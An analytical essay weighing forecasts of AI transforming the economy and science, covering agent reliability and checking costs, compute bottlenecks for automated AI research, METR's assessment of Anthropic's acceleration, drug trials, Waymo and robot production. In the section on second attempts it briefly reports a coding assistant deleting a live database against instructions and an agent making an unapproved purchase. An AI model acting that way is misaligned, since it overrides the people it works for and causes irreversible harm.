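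Checkers also miss some failures. If they catch a share d and each missed failure costs L, the expected cost is a + c + (1 − p)(dH + (1 − d)L). Without checking, it is a + (1 − p)L. The table shows the success rate at which an agent becomes cheaper than a person in three invented cases. In each, the person costs $100, the agent costs $5 and a checker catches 90% of failures.

| Task | Cost of checking | Cost of an undetected error | Success rate needed with checking | Success rate needed without checking |
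|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an internal report | $10 | $150 | 19% | 37% |
| Changing the code of an online shop | $30 | $5,000 | 89% | 98% |
| Choosing a patient's medication | $60 | $1 million | 99.97% | 99.99% |

The same agent could therefore be cost-effective for drafting and unusable in medicine. An agent that is right 90% of the time passes both tests for drafting. In coding, it is cost-effective only with a checker. For medication, the small share of errors the checker misses outweighs everything else, so the agent has to be nearly perfect. Engineers already work to similar standards where failures kill people. Rabanser and colleagues mention the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

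Good tests lower the reliability a coding agent needs. If automated tests cost $5 and caught 99% of failures, the agent would need to succeed only 40% of the time instead of 89%. This is one reason programmers could adopt unreliable agents so early.

The person who saves time by using an agent isn't always the one who has to check its work. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Rachyl Jones, Semafor, 2025) reports a 2025 survey of 1,150 American workers, 40% of whom had received poor AI-generated work in the previous month that they or a colleague had to spend time redoing. A firm may therefore use agents widely and lose money on some of that use.

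Steady progress could still change particular jobs suddenly, because an agent becomes worth using only when it crosses the job's reliability threshold. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to measure how well AI did more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of abrupt jumps. With thresholds as far apart as those in the table, agents that improved this way would take over drafting years before they prescribed medicine.

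Both sides of the debate accept much of this. In the joint essay in Asterisk, they agree that AI will be reliable enough to be useful where a person can reasonably check the work, but that in 2029 it might still be unfit for uses that demand high assurance.

### Human error and second attempts

The calculation above sets the bar for agents too high because it assumes that people never make mistakes. Suppose a doctor chooses the wrong medication 1% of the time, and each mistake again costs $1 million. The expected harm is then $10,000 per patient, far more than the doctor's fee. An unchecked agent now must succeed only about 99% of the time, close to the doctor's own rate. If a checker catches 90% of the agent's errors, it must succeed only 91% of the time.

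This is a strong reply to anyone who demands near-perfection from machines, but it depends on how many errors the checker catches. If the checker caught only half of them, the agent would need to be right 98% of the time. Mistakes that are rare or look convincing may be hard to catch.

People may also handle long tasks better than agents do. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If they had failed at a constant rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on over 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He adds that the data combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern, much as mixing easy and hard tasks does for agents.

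Agents can also check their own work and try again. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a test shows when it has succeeded, then the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.3³, or about 3%. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did better on the Remote Labor Index when a second agent criticised each submission and the first kept revising it. Checking and retrying could make an agent much more reliable without a better model, but would use more computing power.

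But an agent's attempts at the same task are far from independent. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that an agent's repeated runs at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. This consistency makes an agent more predictable, but it also means many of its failures will recur. If an agent lacks a skill or misunderstands what the client wants, a second attempt will probably fail in the same way.

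Retrying also doesn't fix errors that nobody notices. An agent that checks its own work may miss the same errors it missed while doing it, and even a separate automated judge passed about three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as it should have. Where success is hard to recognise, more attempts can just produce a failure that looks more like success.

Some actions can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database against instructions, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's approval. A self-driving car can't retry a turn after a collision. Firms can let agents practise on copies of their systems and require a person to approve irreversible steps, but requiring approval keeps a person in the job.

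Such errors are a stronger objection to the economy claim than to the research claim. In AI research, a failed experiment usually wastes only computing power and time, and researchers can run it again. An AI company could therefore use agents too unreliable for any hospital to accept, as long as it had enough computing power to repeat failed experiments.

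## Experiments and computing power as limits on automated AI research

Even if most of the economy adopts AI slowly, an AI company can use its own models for research immediately. But to find out whether a new training method works, the company has to train a model with it, which takes time on expensive chips. Critics therefore argue that scarce computing power would limit research even if AI wrote all the code.

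### Faster coding moves the queue

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 60 spent writing and fixing code and 40 spent waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the 60 days shrink to 6 and the project takes 46 days, which is only about 2.2 times faster. Waiting now takes 87% of the time, and another tenfold speed-up of the coding would save just over five days. Even with instant coding, the project could not go more than 2.5 times faster than it did originally.

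The 60% is only an example, and the result depends heavily on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder to make research about five times faster, which by this arithmetic would require coding to take up at least 80% of the time. The example also describes a single project whose steps happen one after another. A company runs many projects at once, and its researchers can prepare one test while another is running. The speedup for the whole company depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here means how well extra research labour, from people or AI, can make up for a fixed supply of chips.

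The table uses the economists' weak-link formula, gives research labour and computing power equal weight, and holds computing power fixed.

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed of research with 10 times the labour | Speed of research with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

The effect of adding automated researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. A million brilliant automated researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips if the elasticity is close to 0, whereas at 1 or higher, adding researchers could raise research output without limit even with a fixed number of chips.

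### Two estimates from the same industry

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made what they describe as the first empirical estimate of this elasticity for leading AI companies. In their baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so self-improvement could plausibly speed up without more chips. In their alternative model, the elasticity is about 0, so research could not speed up much without more computing power.

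Unlike the baseline model, the alternative model accounts for the growing computing demands of full-size experiments. If a company's research computing power grows a hundredfold while the training run of a leading AI model also becomes a hundred times larger, the company can run no more full-size experiments than before. Which model is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small AI models or have to test their ideas at the largest scale.

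Whitfill and Wu also had limited data on wages and on how much computing power companies use for research, and they hope to run randomised trials. Their results are a good reason to be unsure about the bottleneck, and neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question alone.

### Getting more from the same chips

Supporters of the fast scenarios can reply that the number of useful results can grow faster than the number of chips. If one idea in 20 works and better judgment raises this to one in ten, the same number of experiments produces twice as many successes. If researchers can test an idea on a model a tenth of the size, they can run about ten times as many tests. AI can also find bugs before a run starts or stop a run that is clearly failing. When researchers find a way to train models with less compute, later experiments need less compute too.

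Tests on small models can mislead, however, because some methods may work only in large models and others may look good in small models but fail in large ones. AI's judgment about which experiments to run may also improve more slowly than its coding, because it takes minutes to find out whether code runs but may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good one.

AI can also increase the demand for experiments. One Anthropic researcher, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, said some promising discoveries came about because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Trying more ideas helps research, but each attempt may need some computing power.

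### What agents contributed by mid-2026

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

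The bottleneck argument would imply this result if research judgment were the scarce input. But two papers are a very small sample, and an agent that can't produce an acceptable paper alone could still save a researcher weeks of engineering.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd extrapolated from these figures that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over to Claude than the first 26% was.

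Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if supervising it takes a lot of time.

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Finding out how much faster the company's models are improving requires measuring the models themselves.

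### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had an unusual opportunity to do so. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews. They had access to internal data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

The near-doubling mentioned earlier comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

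The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company would make about two years of its earlier progress in one year.

The estimate is sensitive to several choices:

- With other reasonable methods of analysis, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).
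- When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4 times. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than theirs.
- Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4 times, by a different route. 80,000 Hours reports his argument that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability.
- The unreleased models raise the figure. Anthropic's documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its own estimate was higher because it included newer models.

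Ord's objection is a good one, because one large jump near the end of a short series can make the whole line look steeper. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores were the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

Outsiders can't check that claim. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. His reason is plausible, but it means that readers have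 to trust METR's judgment for the best evidence on this question.

There are some reasons for that trust. In a public review in May 2026, METR found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed survey. Before seeing the data, METR's staff also didn't expect substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. However, Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

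Well-specified tasks are also the ones AI improves on most easily. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are close to the maximum, and METR is unsure how far the doubling extends to messier work. The index could also understate progress. 80,000 Hours notes that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't been rising much faster, even while AI has been solving famous open problems.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

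METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, was not the cause.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was speeding up their work mostly as an assistant. It could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, though they saw early signs that it soon might.

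Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she worked out how much faster the researchers would have to be for AI to have this effect. The calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithms drive only part of AI progress, so if training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithmic progress has to go about 2.5 to 3 times faster for overall progress to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.
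2. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the elasticity is 1 and the supply of experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to speed up by the square of this figure, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher speed, the necessary speed-up of labour may therefore be around 10 times.

A tenfold speed-up of labour would mean that each researcher did ten days' work in one day. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's. METR's trial in 2025 had already shown that programmers can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

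Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had doubted similar claims, calling it very unlikely that AI was even as useful as having everyone at Anthropic work four times faster. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model of research the post describes, had expected overall progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong.

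In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the economist Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI. Unlike Ord, he accepts the doubling, although he had expected to cast doubt on it when he tested it against public data. But he argues that if AI makes researchers faster, they can use more chips, so a company has a strong incentive to give them more. The extra experiments would then account for some of the progress. METR's statement about computing power refers to training, whereas Tadepalli means the chips that run experiments.

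He uses Greenblatt's equation, in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With computing power fixed, labour would have to speed up by a factor of about 5.3 to make software progress 2.5 times faster. If the company increased computing power in proportion to labour, both would need to rise only by a factor of 2.5, and labour would account for 55% of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% gives AI a share of about 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

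If Anthropic doubled its progress with its usual growth in experiments, labour can make up for scarce chips surprisingly well. But if it also needed many more experiments, the doubling doesn't show how fast research could go on a fixed supply of chips. The public part of METR's report doesn't contain enough information to tell these cases apart, and Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks.

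### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company's published estimates stayed below that threshold until November. In August it wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz.

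The private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it had plausibly passed 2 already. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97 times.

"Less than two" was therefore true of the central estimate but gave readers the wrong impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said the public report understated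 the acceleration overall.

The gap between Anthropic's estimates and METR's is small compared with the uncertainty in either. A speed-up of 1.5 times is well within METR's range, and METR had newer models to measure. Anthropic then moved closer to METR's view. In its stock market filing, Anthropic first warned that it might imminently meet the definition. 80,000 Hours reports that in a later version Anthropic said it had met it, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models.

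### Whether a doubling can grow

The fast scenarios need much more than a single doubling. Each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner, even though ideas become harder to find. If the next improvement takes three times as much research effort as the last, progress slows down when the better model makes research only twice as productive and speeds up when it makes research four times as productive.

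Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of when AI will be able to do all AI research from the question of whether that automation would lead to an explosion of capability. He updated strongly towards earlier full automation, because AI was better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He updated only moderately on whether an explosion would follow. He breaks the feedback loop into three links: from better models to more research labour, from labour to total research effort, and from effort back to better models.

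Davidson now considers the first link much stronger than he did before. On the second, he argues that a doubling without a visible shortage of computing power rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen from economists. In the table above, that would exclude an elasticity near 0 and cast doubt on 0.5, where research can never go more than twice as fast. Tadepalli's point weakens this inference, since a larger supply of experiments could produce the same doubling at a low elasticity. Davidson thinks limits that appear somewhat later were always the most plausible, and METR's results don't exclude them.

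METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training, experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

Cotra notes that without faster growth in computing power, AI's contribution must keep rising just to maintain the new pace. If the acceleration compounds, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation is very uncertain because it extends a trend that is only about a year old.

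In September 2026, before METR's report, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that the loop in which AI helps to build better AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses the phrase "lossy self-improvement" for such a loop when friction uses up part of the gain. METR's doubling is compatible with a lossy loop, since a speed-up can be large and still level off.

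The kind of improvement AI brings may matter as much as its size. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't fully replace one another, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency gets more AI labour out of each chip, while greater capability reduces the number of tasks that need people. In such a model, the human tasks eventually limit what efficiency alone can achieve, so the self-improvement loop continues only if AI also learns to do those tasks. Narayanan similarly expects self-improvement to bring speed before creativity. But the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so a company that had automated every human task could still have to wait for its chips to run the experiments.

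Davidson also raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on methods that only become useful in larger models. If so, part of the past decade's progress in algorithms came from building larger computers, and an AI company that tried to speed up its research with a fixed supply of chips would find fewer new methods than its record suggests.

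## Laboratory work, clinical trials and learning from the real world

A company can buy more chips, but it can't make cells divide faster or find out today how a patient will be doing in five years. Some knowledge comes only from watching what happens in the world. Societies also limit experiments on people, so researchers can't always run the trial that would teach them most. If progress depends on this kind of knowledge, even a superintelligence would have to wait for it.

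### What remains if discovery takes no time

A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop. The durations below are round, illustrative figures, and individual drugs vary widely.

| Stage | Rough duration | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target in the body and finding a molecule that acts on it | 3 years | Most of it, though someone still has to make the molecules and try them on cells |
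| Improving the molecule | 2 years | Most of it, with the same limit |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 year | Little, unless regulators accept simulations instead |
| Phase 1 trial, with a few dozen volunteers | 1 year | Planning and recruitment, but not the waiting |
| Phase 2 trial, with a few hundred patients | 2 years | Planning and recruitment, but not the waiting |
| Phase 3 trial, often with thousands of patients | 3 years | Planning and recruitment, but not the waiting |
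| Review by the regulator | 1 year | Writing and checking the application |

The total is 13 years. If the first two stages took no time, 8 years would remain, so the whole process would be only about 1.6 times faster. If the review were also instant, the process would still take 7 years. If the superintelligence in *AI 2027* designed a cancer drug in January 2028, patients would get it in about 2036 on the 8-year schedule.

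This delay applies to each drug, but the number of new drugs could still rise a lot. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI chose candidates so well that only half failed, the same number of trials would produce five times as many new drugs, though the first would still be eight years away. Slow trials are therefore a strong objection to the idea that AI will transform medicine by 2030, but a weak objection to predictions of very large changes by 2040.

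A drug that works very well also needs a smaller trial. By the usual statistical standards, each of the two groups in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. An effect of 0.2 requires 400 patients per group, while an effect of 0.8 requires 25. But a small trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 patients must take the drug for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

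In *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, Ryu multiplies the productivity of four research stages and concludes that the weakest stage limits the whole. The formula is more optimistic than this conclusion, because making any one stage ten times more productive makes the product ten times larger, even if the others don't improve. Slow trials cap progress only if better design can't make up for them.

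### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He counts those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. This system would design experiments and direct laboratory robots or people, as the head of a laboratory does.

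Amodei lists five things that would limit such a system:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* Some systems are so chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- *Constraints from people.* These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
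- *Physical laws.*

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by developing cell experiments that replace slower ones on animals. He also thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have been made years earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Amodei believes that most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so millions of AIs could pursue many at once.

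His forecast for medicine depends on much shorter trials. He blames much of their length on drugs that barely work, and points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. He thinks a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish, and that researchers would need only "a few tries". Three tries in a row would take three years at that speed, compared with 24 years if each took eight.

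The Covid-19 vaccines were an unusually easy case. So many people were catching the virus that the trials produced results within months, and regulators first authorised the vaccines for emergency use. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would have neither advantage. Amodei acknowledges this problem for anti-ageing drugs, and hopes researchers will find early signs in the body that predict the long-term result. They would first have to show that the signs do predict it, which would also take time.

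Even Amodei is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year. His estimate therefore supports a transformation during the 2030s more strongly than one within months of superintelligence.

### Two decades of learning to drive

In a passage that Alexander quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve by trying, collecting data and trying again. AlphaZero needed only a few hours because it could lose any number of games without hurting anyone. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of testing on real roads could be only slightly more ambitious than the last. Some faults also appear only in use. *Lab vs. Life* mentions Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

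Alphabet's Waymo now sells driverless rides in 15 American markets. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It gave a record 1.5 million rides in California in September, but its cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

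Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's own figures of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo's driving on freeways has gone much worse. It began driving on California's freeways in November 2025, paused in May 2026 after cars drove into construction sites, and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The state then barred it from freeways in November as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars had entered closed lanes since 1 October, three of them days after Waymo changed its operations to reduce the risk. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways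 after construction zone incidents* adds that Waymo's cars had also passed stopped school buses and entered flooded streets.

This record supports both sides. A tenfold rise in rides in about two years shows that a technology can spread quickly after very long development. But Waymo still enters new cities in steps, from closed courses to phased tests on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, while Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is still below 0.01%.

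### The teenager at the wheel

Alexander replies that the world can't be what makes AI slow to learn to drive, because teenagers learn in a few months and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours of practice. He argues that AI is slower because it is less data-efficient, meaning that it learns less from each example. He sees no reason to assume that AI will stay worse than people at this or, as with persuasion, that it will stop at the human level. He applies the same argument to knowledge of society, since ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day to learn from.

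The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly teenagers learn, because a 16-year-old has already spent roughly 90,000 waking hours learning how objects move and what people are likely to do. Even counting those hours, people learn from far less experience than Waymo's cars do. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million miles would amount to almost 14 million hours, about 150 times as many, and its cars still misread traffic cones. However, teenagers crash often, and robotaxis have to meet a much higher standard than "passable".

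To match the teenager, an AI would have to apply what it already knows to a new setting, remember what it learns there, and recognize when a task is beyond its ability. The evidence of progress is mixed and mostly indirect. Language models can pick up a simple task from a few examples in a prompt, but they normally don't retain what they learned after the conversation ends. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a model that learned from 10 million planetary orbits. It predicted orbits very well but didn't work out the law of gravity, which would have let it predict unfamiliar orbits from a few observations.

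Waymo's trouble on freeways may have a similar cause. According to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, blames the company's move to a system that learns from examples instead of following engineers' rules. Such a system can make mistakes when something familiar, like a gap between two cones, appears in an unusual place.

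Alexander is right that people prove much better learning is possible, but their example doesn't show when AI will achieve it. He also addresses only learning, and someone still has to check the result. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. If self-driving cars were exactly that dangerous, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be e^(−rn), where r is the death rate per mile. This chance falls to 5% at n = 3/r, or 250 million miles. A company would therefore have to drive its cars about that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

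At Waymo's current pace this takes 15 months, but a company with a tenth of its fleet would need more than 12 years. Regulators can judge sooner from injuries, which are far more common. Still, a teenager gets a licence after a short test partly because we know how millions of earlier teenagers drove after passing, and a new kind of AI has no such history.

### The shortage of data from real work

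Computers can't simulate most jobs well, which makes those jobs more like driving than chess. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* covers the dispute over whether this would slow an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, thinks an AI that could quickly learn law, games and drug discovery from digital practice would have found a general way of learning. It might then need only a small sample of real work to confirm that the method carries over. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and he expects the market to "find a way".

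Tom Reed, formerly of the AI governance research centre GovAI, objects that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Even AI research relies on skills that people learn on the job, such as running a huge computing cluster or judging which ideas are worth testing. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed thinks the recordings would take months to collect and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He thinks such delays would stretch an AI takeoff by several years.

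Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments for AI developers, and he says the shortage of human experts limits how fast it can work. His account is good evidence about current methods, though he accepts that this could change. If Reed is right, the one-year takeoff in *AI 2027* is much too fast, but a delay of several years would still be much shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

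Mathematics, where AI advanced fastest in 2026, has no such shortage. An AI can invent problems, attempt them, keep the answers that pass a check and train the next model on those, without anyone having to grow cells or follow patients. We would expect this contrast if slow feedback is the limit, and it makes success in mathematics a poor guide to how soon AI could cure a disease. AI research falls in between, because code is quick to test but new training methods need computing power.

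### Whether AI could slow science

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that AI might make science slower. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but they find no sign that progress sped up to match:

- Park and colleagues used citations to identify papers that displaced earlier work, and found that the number of breakthroughs stayed roughly constant. The measure is imperfect, since it doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive.
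- When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, they rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones.
- In 1970, about 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old. By 2015 the share was 50%, though committees may simply be taking longer to recognise good work.
- Bloom and colleagues found falling output per researcher in semiconductors, farming and medicine.

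Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the flood of papers is part of the problem, because scientists can read only so many and tend to fall back on famous ones. AI makes it easier to produce papers and to publish mistakes. Even before generative AI, errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Accurate predictions can also keep a wrong theory alive, as they did for the Earth-centred model of the universe.

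*AI won't fix a broken system*, in The Biologist, also cites research by Hao and colleagues, which it lists as a 2026 paper in Nature. The research found that papers using AI were more likely to solve known problems than to raise new ones. But scientists may choose AI for problems that are already well defined, so the finding doesn't show that AI narrowed their interests.

The strongest objection, from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that the essay answers predictions about curing cancer and doubling the human lifespan with evidence about tools like the language models of July 2025, while the people making those predictions mean a very different future AI. An AI that could read every paper and check every calculation would remove the shortage of attention and many of the errors.

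The number of scientists has already grown enormously without a matching increase in progress, which is a reason to doubt that millions of AI researchers would speed science up tenfold. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Demis Hassabis describing AlphaFold as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". If medicine had lacked only researchers' time, a gain of that size would be obvious in hospitals by now.

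Amodei's argument is a possible answer. He credits the great discoveries to a few exceptional people, and the past century added many more researchers but not necessarily many more exceptional ones. We can't tell from history what millions of exceptional researchers would achieve. They would still need laboratories to test their ideas, and the first drugs they designed would still have to go through trials.

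## How fast robots, factories and power supply could be built

The industrial part of the fast scenarios needs far more capable robots than anyone makes today. The special economic zones of *AI 2027* produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028, only a year after superintelligence arrives. Whether that is a large number depends on what counts as a robot. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated world output in 2025 for Epoch AI:

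| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The world already makes about four million robots a month, if vacuum cleaners and drones are counted. But the scenario requires machines that can build factories and more robots. Today's humanoids, though closest in shape to a human worker, can't do that.

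A million humanoids a month would be 750 times the 2025 output, or about 9.6 doublings. Counting from mid-2025, output would reach that level in early 2035 if it doubled every year, and in mid-2033 if it doubled every ten months, the recent pace for four-legged robots. At the recent pace for humanoids, it would do so in spring 2030, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend. It starts from a tiny base, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work. To reach a million a month by the end of 2028, output would have to double about every four months.

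The scenario doesn't require that pace throughout, because its superintelligence doesn't take over until the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière project that the world will be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by then. Output would have to grow 60-fold during 2028, doubling every two months.

Even so, making a million robots a month would not transform the world economy immediately. The 12 million robots built in a year, working around the clock, could put in about as many hours as 50 million people with ordinary jobs, and the world has more than three billion workers. The larger changes in the scenario depend on rapid growth continuing afterwards.

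### The precedent of Willow Run

*AI 2027* supports its figures with the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making planes and tanks. It assumes that a million superintelligences could manage such a conversion about five times faster. American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. That is a 105-fold rise in five years, or a doubling every nine months. Five times faster would be a doubling every 1.8 months, slightly faster than the scenario requires. The figures are therefore consistent, but they depend on the factor of five, which *AI 2027* describes as a reasonable but very uncertain guess.

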